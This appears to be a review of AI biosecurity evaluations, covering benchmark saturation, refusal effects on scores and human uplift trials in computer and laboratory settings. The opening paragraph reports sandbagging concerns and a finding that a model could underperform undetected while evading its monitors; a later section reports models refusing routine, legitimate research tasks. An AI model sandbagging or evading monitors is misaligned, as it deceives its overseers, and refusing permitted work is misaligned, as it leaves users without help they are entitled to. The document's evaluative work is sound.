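In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results as a slight decline on the biological tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for the Critical level. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical designation but isn't sure. He also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. That finding makes a small decline harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 held back on the biology tests.

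### How little of this is chemistry

Developers usually report "biological and chemical" capabilities together, but nearly all the tests are biological. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on biological and chemical capabilities, but its headings refer to tests of "High biological capabilities" and "Critical biological capabilities". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", none of which appears from its title to be about chemistry. OpenAI can write chemistry tests, since the same document includes a section on medicinal chemistry among its tests of beneficial capabilities.

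WMDP has fewer questions on chemistry than on biology. Shanghai AI Lab's chemical test covers hazardous knowledge, reasoning and refusals, but the lab has no chemical version of its biological troubleshooting test. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can help scale up production. An evaluator could test this with questions about correcting and scaling up a harmless industrial process. Chemical engineers could write and mark the questions, much as virologists do for SecureBio.

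For now, the gap may not change many decisions. OpenAI already treats GPT-6.2 as High for biology and chemistry together, so its chemical safeguards don't depend on a separate chemical score. The gap would matter for a model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology, such as a smaller model trained for the chemical industry. It would also matter for deciding whether a model had reached Critical in chemistry, because good results on virology questions are a poor guide to chemical capability.

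### Saturation

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight AI labs and found that the publicly described benchmarks in their most recent model cards had all saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. A benchmark saturates when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models or informs a decision.

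A benchmark can stop being useful for decisions before it stops separating models. The virology test still separates models, since the best score is only about 61 percent, but it stopped being useful for Anthropic's decisions once all the company's models beat the experts. It might have stayed useful for longer if Anthropic had compared its models with a team of experts who could consult each other.

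Ellison and colleagues at RAND studied saturation with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question provides about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when P is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. A question that a model gets right 98 percent of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time. Hundreds of easy questions can therefore make a benchmark look large while adding almost nothing.

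Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which a single average could easily hide. If a model already answers 80 easy questions correctly on a 100-question test and improves from 4 to 12 correct on the 20 difficult ones, its total rises only from 84 to 92 percent, even though its score on the difficult questions has tripled.

Making a benchmark harder can make it less relevant to its threat model. World Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of experts have, so it is a reasonable test for a threat model in which a language model replaces a scarce specialist. It is much less useful for a threat model about a novice, who might need only patient help with ordinary work. If evaluators keep replacing saturated questions with harder ones, a benchmark that began as a test of help for novices can become a test of help for experts without anyone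 having decided to change the threat model.

Making a test more like real work may be a better way to make it harder. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which a benchmark built on charts from scientific papers may miss. A novice asking a model for help would have this sort of material to show it.

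### Leaked questions and refusals

A model's training data may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. If a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and can answer half of the rest, it will score 60 percent instead of 50. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good, so it matters more that developers describe their tests properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' descriptions against a reporting standard called STREAM. Keeping questions private is also safer, because a good set of dangerous questions and answers would be useful to an attacker. The questions that developers can publish are therefore likely to be the less dangerous ones.

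Models can also use shortcuts, such as picking longer statements because the correct ones tend to be longer. SecureBio made a second version of its virology test that is more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, which is good evidence that shortcuts don't explain its score.

Refusals can make a score too low. SecureBio sometimes reports two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that leaves them out. Neither shows how the model would score if it answered every question. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, that score would lie between a(1 − r) and a(1 − r) + r. For a model that refuses 35 percent and gets 70 percent of the rest right, it could be anywhere from 45.5 to 80.5 percent. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about high-concern pathogens and beat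 GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Because it answered so few questions, and probably the least alarming ones, this result is almost no evidence of which model has more knowledge.

The DNA screening test is a starker example. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8 percent on it without safeguards. An early version with only the external filters switched off refused about 2 percent of requests, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied another version that refused all of them. If refusals counted as failures, that last version would score zero, even though it was the same underlying model with different safeguards.

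It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined one of the ABLE protein-design tasks, then offered a "safer" alternative that met many of the original requirements. On several tasks, its raw score was higher than the share of attempts it agreed to make. Excluding every attempt that included a refusal would discard these partial successes.

Models can refuse harmless proxy tasks too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Each refused between 7 and 74 percent of 61 routine research tasks, and many refused legitimate work at least as often as tasks with a hidden hazard. Turner (2026) also encountered refusals while preparing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of how far benchmark results are from an estimate of actual risk. Turner asked a group of AI agents to check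 the review's facts, but got refusals from nearly every model and checked them by hand instead.

For a closed model, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators without that access can still measure what an ordinary user would get from the released product, as long as they don't report the result as a measure of what the model can do.

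## Measuring how much a model helps people

Unlike a benchmark, a human uplift trial tests people using a model. Its result depends heavily on who takes part, how well they can use a model, what the control group may use, how long people have, what counts as success, and whether the model's safeguards are on. In one trial with models from mid-2025, novices who had the models more than tripled their accuracy on computer-based problems. In another, novices with models of the same generation were no more likely than a control group to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

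### The early studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Soice and colleagues took the answers as a sign that language models would widen access to dangerous viruses. But no group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they probably knew better than most beginners what to ask.

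*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, added a control group. Teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios. They had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a language model. Peppin and colleagues count 45 participants, which would make 15 teams, but the main comparison involved only 12 teams, or 36 people.

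Specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the scores:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average of each is 3. Under this formula, much as in a risk chain, a strong part can't make up for a weak one. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the researchers could have detected a difference of about one point, but not one this small. The specialists judged no plan satisfactory.

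Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two of the extra teams knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The other extra team, whose members knew language models well but not biology, wrote the highest-scoring plan, mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully rather than by using the model. However, fewer specialists scored that plan, and they skipped a discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the study looked only at planning.

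OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher. On a similar scale for completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction, and that gain would have been significant.

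Such corrections guard against false alarms. That is usually sensible, but in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI pointed out. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the correction, so that readers can see when a conclusion depends on it.

### Whom to test, and against what

Participants should start with roughly the same abilities as the attacker in the threat model, which can be hard to arrange. OpenAI found that its student participants were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25, so it drew no strong conclusions about students in general.

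Random assignment evens out differences between people only if there are enough people. RAND's control group had four teams, and one used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. That team scored lowest of the four, which may have made the models seem more helpful in that scenario than they were.

Control groups in these trials usually have the internet but no language models, so the trials measure the total help that people get from language models, not what a new model adds to the ones they already have. This comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's definition of High, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 30 percent with last year's best public model, and 33 percent with a new one. The new model has an uplift ratio of 3.3 against the internet and 1.1 against the older model. A developer could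 truthfully report either number, so a trial that includes both comparison groups is much more useful than a trial with one.

Researchers also have to keep the control group away from AI, which is difficult now that search engines put AI answers above their results. If a fifth of the control group in this example secretly used last year's model, the group's success rate would rise from 10 to 14 percent, and that model's apparent uplift would fall from 3 to about 2.1.

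Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to test the model working alone as well. They compare the person who has the model with whichever does better alone:

S = (performance of the person with the model) / (the higher of the person's and the model's performance alone)

If S is below 1 because the model does best alone, people using the model would have done better by submitting its answer unchanged. The uplift ratio can still be large, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't, not with the model alone.

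### Safeguards, training and time

A trial with safeguards on measures how much the released product helps people, while a trial with them off measures the help available to someone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model. Mouton and colleagues tested models with their safeguards on, and one model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to the internet, so the study's result may partly reflect refusals.

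In one OpenAI study, biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version. Refusals or technical errors appeared in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the biologists'. The biologists gained more from GPT-4, but this could be because of their expertise or because of the version they used. Giving each version to half of each group would have separated these explanations, but it would also have given more people access to a model that doesn't refuse.

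Training participants matters because an attacker may have months to learn how to use a model well, while a volunteer may give up after one bad answer. In its trial, OpenAI taught participants about good questions and common errors, then gave them time to practise. Even so, some people who had GPT-4 never used it. Researchers can defend that as realistic, since attackers may ignore useful tools too, but the trial therefore measured the effect of having access to a model, not of using it well. A trial meant to represent the most capable attackers needs thoroughly trained participants.

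Extra time can help people learn to use the model, but it can also help the control group catch up. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After everyone had a second attempt, the totals were four and three, which lowered the uplift ratio from 3 to 1.3.

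With ten people, both ratios could easily be due to chance. In the final laboratory test of what participants had made, the totals were three and two. Experts also advised people who got stuck, so the study provides little evidence about somebody working entirely alone.

### A task that can show a difference

Romero-Severson and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to run such a trial. They concluded that a good task should be safe even if participants make mistakes, too hard for nearly everyone in the control group, and representative of the work in the threat model. It should also have separate parts and a result that does not depend on an observer's opinion.

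Their own task turned out to be too easy, since most of the control group completed it. But a task can also be so hard that nearly everybody fails, with or without a model. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A rise from 30 to 60 percent needs about 43 people per group. A rise from 5 to 10 percent, which is also a doubling, needs about 470. Researchers who misjudge how hard the task is can therefore end up with a trial a tenth of the size they needed.

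Researchers can divide the task into parts and give anyone who fails the first part a working sample so they can try the second. This shows which parts the model helps with and produces more data. However, participants don't have to work with the results of their earlier mistakes, as a real attacker would.

The measure of success should follow from the threat model too. Recording a pass or fail may be enough if the attacker only needs to complete a procedure, but if the attacker needs a certain quantity, it is better to measure how much of a harmless substitute participants produce. Physical measurements are also harder to skew than graders' scores. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, so their higher completeness scores might partly reflect how much they wrote rather than how much they knew.

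Researchers disagree about how useful statistical tests are in these trials. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal hypothesis testing makes little sense because people vary so much and the trials will nearly always be small. They would instead collect detailed observations of how people use the model and where they go wrong.

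Such observations can reveal problems that a success rate would not. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, and it can't learn that by observing ten people.

A fivefold improvement seems too high a threshold, because even a doubling would matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the model. If 5 percent of people succeed unaided, a trial with about 64 people per group would very probably detect a rise to 25 percent, but it would detect a rise to 10 percent less than a third of the time.

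### Novices and experts at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some participants could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Their accuracy was a little over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the control group, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates.

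On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

The trial had few participants for the number of benchmarks it used. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. This design controls for differences in ability because it compares each person with themselves, but the sample is still small. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, mostly one each. Some participants in both groups had experience in testing language models, so although they were beginners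 at biology, they may have been better than other beginners at getting good answers from a model.

Even so, the models often scored higher alone than people did using them. On a test of everyday laboratory methods, people with models scored 25.3 percent, while a model alone scored 49.2 percent. S was therefore about 0.5, so people would have scored roughly twice as high by copying the model's answers. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, but people who know less than the model may reject correct ones. On one benchmark of very difficult general questions, people with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. This is weak evidence that the people added anything, because a few of them had found questions from that benchmark online.

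People with models did no better on a long virology problem, scoring 53.4 percent compared with 58.2 percent for people without them. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed the need for a search that models would have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused, so the result is hard to interpret.

The models' safeguards were on, but 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. The models' help also left many participants overconfident. When those with models said they were completely confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the control group. Even the higher rate would be a poor basis for months of laboratory work.

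Anthropic's trials compare written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the uplift ratios from its system cards. In the trial of acquisition plans for Claude Opus 4, the ratio was 2.5 for Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only the Opus 4 ratio was statistically significant. In an earlier trial, however, Sonnet 3.7 had a significant ratio of 2.1. Because the same model's results differed this much between two trials, small differences between models in separate trials are poor evidence of progress.

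In the trials where biologists with PhDs planned a difficult piece of virology, the ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The rise is consistent with the general improvement in the models, but the collected figures don't include the number of biologists or a margin of error. The ratios are also hard to compare with those for novices, who start lower and have more room to improve. A plan that scores twice as high is not twice as likely to work, because one critical failure can ruin it.

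### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

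All participants received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have the models and 76 to a control group with only the internet. Training both groups meant that the people with models did not also receive extra teaching. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, and participants could not email anyone or post questions online. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

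The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for work involved in making a virus. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tested whether participants could handle small amounts of liquid and measure genetic material. Participants knew what result they needed but received no instructions for getting it, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

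Nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, four in the group with models (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent, respectively, because experts and pilot tests had led them to expect much easier tasks.

Results on the separate tasks were more favorable to model use. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison deserves somewhat less weight because people who keep attending are no longer a random selection.

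Hong and colleagues then combined the results from the five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more useful as a rough estimate than as proof of an effect.

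They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of people with models than without got that far. This is weaker evidence than the same result in 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the four before it. Still, the pattern appeared in all four tasks, and the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent. The models may have been most useful at the start, when a beginner has to choose an approach and work out which materials to request.

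Participants with and without language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more confident that models would have helped. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to show the model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the results much.

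### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used largely the same generation of models, so better models can't explain the difference in results. Part of the difference comes from how the trials report them. An odds ratio of 4.16 looks three times as large as a ratio of 1.4, but success rates rose about 3.4 times in one trial and 1.4 times in the other, which is a fairer comparison and still a large gap.

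Benchmark questions also leave novices less to do, because an expert has already picked out the details that matter. In the laboratory, novices had to pick out those details themselves and then decide whether to believe the answer. Zhang's participants may also have been better at asking models questions.

The laboratory results only partly support the common explanation that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill. More than half of the control group managed to grow cells, even though this requires clean technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models often gave wrong information about it, although language models are supposed to be good at supplying knowledge. They gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials.

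People should be cautious about relying on the laboratory result now, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and part of the problem was mistakes about sequences and materials, which developers can expect to reduce. Better models might have changed little if the whole problem had been manual skill. On one computer task in designing DNA fragments, Zhang's programmers scored 77.8 percent with models and 16.7 percent without them. The undergraduates might have done better with more help of that kind.

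Researchers could study the gap between written and laboratory results directly by giving the same people both kinds of test. Written trials would be a reasonable substitute for laboratory trials if the people who gain most from a model on paper also gain most in the laboratory. If the two gains are unrelated, even a very large gain on paper would be weak evidence of a gain in the laboratory.

A reliable link would also let evaluators keep up with new releases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores with an equation of the form

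U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a benchmark score and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. The difficulty is that estimating the weights takes many comparable trials, and the existing ones use different tasks, people and measures. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose something more practical for now, which is to run one or a few large trials, find the exact points at which models help, and turn those points into a benchmark.

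### People nobody has tested in a laboratory

Both laboratory trials tested beginners working alone. There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of teams, experienced biologists, or people with a year or two of laboratory training. There is also none in chemistry.

Experienced scientists are the most important group missing from these trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that a model's effect may depend on what its user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial could give biologists a harmless task from outside their speciality. Biologists would cost more than undergraduates, but fewer of them would fail at the basics, so a smaller trial might be enough.

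The table shows which threat model each trial can inform.

| Trial | Design | Population | Outcome | Threat model it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | One hour with chatbots, no control group | 9 to 12 people without scientific training | Chatbots gave information the researchers found worrying | None by itself, because there was no comparison |
| Mouton and colleagues | Seven weeks of planning, safeguards on | 12 teams of three with mixed skills, plus 3 extra teams | Plans scored 0.22 points lower with models, not significant | A small group planning an attack with the released models of 2023 |
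| OpenAI | Written tasks in sessions of up to five hours | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant | An individual looking for information about known threats |
| Anthropic's acquisition trials | Written plans, compared with the internet alone | Participants planning how to acquire a known weapon | Scores 1.5 to 2.5 times as high, depending on model and trial | An individual planning to obtain a known weapon |
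| Anthropic's virology trials | Planning a difficult piece of virology | Biologists with PhDs | Scores 1.32 to 1.97 times as high, depending on the model | A trained scientist who needs help with planning and design |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight benchmarks, several models, up to 13 hours | 57 biology novices, some experienced with models | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% | A novice who needs knowledge or computer-based design |
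| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Three-day laboratory procedure, two attempts, expert help when stuck | 10 people with no biology laboratory experience | 4 of 5 finished with the model, 3 of 5 without | A beginner with an equipped laboratory and occasional advice |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks in a laboratory, safety classifiers off, no human help | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 5.2% completed the core sequence with models, 6.6% without | A lone beginner who already has a laboratory and materials |

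## Interpreting a result: no effect, a large effect, a saturated score

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of novices with language models completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Whether this is reassuring about the models of 2026 depends on why the earlier models didn't help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes two common reactions. Some people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Better models would change little if tacit knowledge was the obstacle, but could change a great deal if the earlier models were too weak.

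### Four explanations of one null result

There are at least four plausible explanations for the result, and each leads to a different prediction about newer models.

| Explanation | Evidence from the trial | What to expect from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is the barrier | Both groups rated YouTube above any single model | Little change, unless they become much better at teaching physical technique |
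| The models gave wrong advice | They often supplied incorrect sequences and materials | A larger benefit at the steps where the errors occurred |
| Participants drew too little out of the models | Four in ten never uploaded a photograph | A larger benefit if people get better at using models, or if models cope better with vague questions |
| The trial was too small | Only nine people completed the core sequence | At least the modest benefit that a larger trial might already have found in 2025 |

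More than one of these explanations can be true, and the model's failures are hard to separate from the novice's. A novice who leaves out an important detail may get a wrong answer from a model that would have answered an expert correctly. Whichever is to blame, a newer model that asks for the missing detail would avoid the error.

The evidence on whether participants used the models badly is mixed. Their total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Heavier users did no better at growing cells, but using a model more doesn't necessarily mean using it well. Participants managed to get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but had much more trouble with assembling DNA, where the model had to analyse sequences.

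One of the trial's authors says in an essay for the research organisation METR (2026) that such trials measure a combination of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. The trial could therefore underestimate how much the same models would help people who had months to learn to use them, or who had tools that others had built around the models. The essay also says that researchers don't yet know whether trials underestimate or overestimate the real effect.

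### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows how much the trial's size matters. Suppose that 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model, that models truly double this to 13.2 percent, and that each group has 76 people. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 76] ≈ 0.048

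The true difference of 0.066 is about 1.37 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.645, so the chance of detecting the doubling is roughly

Φ(1.37 − 1.645) ≈ 0.39

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The trial would therefore miss a real doubling about six times in ten. This is a normal approximation. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious when so few people succeed and would miss the doubling more often.

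By their own estimate, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. In the control group, 6.6 percent succeeded, so those ratios correspond to success rates of about 12 and 17.5 percent among people with access to models.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the success rate fivefold, to 33 percent, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing novices' chances of success, leaving them unchanged, or doubling them, compared with using the internet alone.

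Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, also explains, less formally, that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people had finished with models and two fewer without, the counts would have been six and three instead of four and five.

A small trial will often find no clear difference even when a model helps a good deal, so anyone who reports a null result should state the smallest effect the trial would probably have detected.

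### When two theories predict the same result

A larger trial would settle whether the smaller one missed a benefit by chance. If it also found no benefit, it wouldn't show whether the cause was wrong advice or a lack of hands-on skill, because either would produce that result.

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to make this precise, as in this example with invented numbers. Before the trial, the evaluator gives 40 percent probability to the theory that hands-on skill is the barrier, 40 percent to the theory that the models' advice is too often wrong, and 20 percent to the theory that the models already help novices a great deal. After a null result, the evaluator multiplies each probability by the chance of that result under the theory, then rescales the products so they add up to 100 percent.

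| Theory | Probability before | Chance of a null result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is the barrier | 40% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 49% |
| The advice is too often wrong | 40% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 49% |
| The models already help a great deal | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |

The null result nearly eliminates the theory that models already help a great deal. The other two theories, one about hands-on skill and one about wrong advice, remain as likely as each other, as they were before the trial. The result gives no new reason to prefer the first of these to the second, though someone who had always believed in the importance of hands-on skill might feel vindicated.

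To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. The participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks provide this evidence, because they show what people were trying to do when they failed.

### Where the participants failed

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND used those records to reconstruct what had happened, and Rodriguez and colleagues published the analysis in November 2026. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which began at a computer and continued in the laboratory. A language model should be most useful in the computer part, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them.

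Of the 77 people with access to language models, 60 requested materials for this task. The original study counted 56 of these requests as correct, and 12 people went on to succeed. That implied a 21 percent success rate at the hands-on stage (12 of 56), so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right ones, and 29 of those had also used a suitable method. Since 12 of the 29 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41 percent.

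| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among those who requested materials, 31 people failed with an unworkable plan and 17 failed with a workable one. To continue the invented example, suppose the evaluator thinks wrong advice is six times as likely as a lack of hands-on skill to produce this many unworkable plans. The odds, which were even after the null result, become 6 to 1 in favour of wrong advice. However, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed. If the evaluator gives this a probability of 0.8 under the skill theory and 0.3 under the advice theory, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent for wrong advice. Other evaluators would choose other numbers,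 but they could use the same records to update their odds.

The 41 percent figure is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who used the wrong pieces or method might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 people with a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the rest. If none of the other 31 could have done the bench work, even with a perfect plan, the rate for all 60 would be 20 percent.

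Using each person's last attempt can also misidentify why they failed. Someone might start with the right pieces, fail because of poor technique, conclude that the plan was wrong and switch to a worse one. The analysis would count this as a planning failure, although the original problem was manual skill.

These counts also cover only the people with models. About 18 percent of the control group succeeded at the same task, compared with 16 percent of those with models, so people could evidently find a workable plan on the internet. A full explanation of the null result needs the same counts for the control group. If the control group chose the wrong pieces just as often, the models' bad advice gave people no advantage but didn't set them back.

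SecureBio had a stake in the answer because it had argued a month earlier that the tacit-knowledge barrier is a myth. The researchers also chose a part of the work where they expected models to be able to give correct advice. Neither fact makes the counts wrong, but a similar analysis of a more physical task might well show that skill mattered more.

### How the finding ages

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors that the trial's models made, and cope much better with badly written questions. They conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift, as both the wrong-advice and poor-use explanations predict.

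*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It tests whether models can produce a complete plan for assembling DNA and using it, which is a harder problem than the simplified one in the trial. GPT-6 Astra, the best model it tested, passed 27 percent of the tasks that required a full experimental plan. Its failed plans typically seemed complete and well reasoned, but a novice would struggle to catch their errors because noticing them required already knowing what the experiment needed.

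Given ten attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 at least once. This helps a user who can tell which of the ten plans works. A novice mostly can't tell without trying them in the laboratory, where each failure uses up time and materials. An attacker with months to spare might get closer to that score than the trial's participants could in eight weeks.

The counts from the reanalysis also allow a rough, illustrative projection. Suppose a 2026 model gave a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41 percent of them then succeeded. About 25 people would assemble the DNA instead of 12. If completions of the whole core sequence rose in the same proportion, they would go from four to about eight, or 11 percent of the group. That is a real improvement on 5.2 percent, but with a control group at 6.6 percent, another trial of the same size would probably not detect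 the difference. The true figure could be higher, because the projection excludes any help newer models would give with the other tasks, or lower, because 41 percent is an upper estimate.

The trial's result for the control group should last fairly well, because people's ability to learn laboratory work from websites and videos changes slowly. But the result for people with models was out of date almost immediately. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, but Opus 4.1 arrived only four days before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

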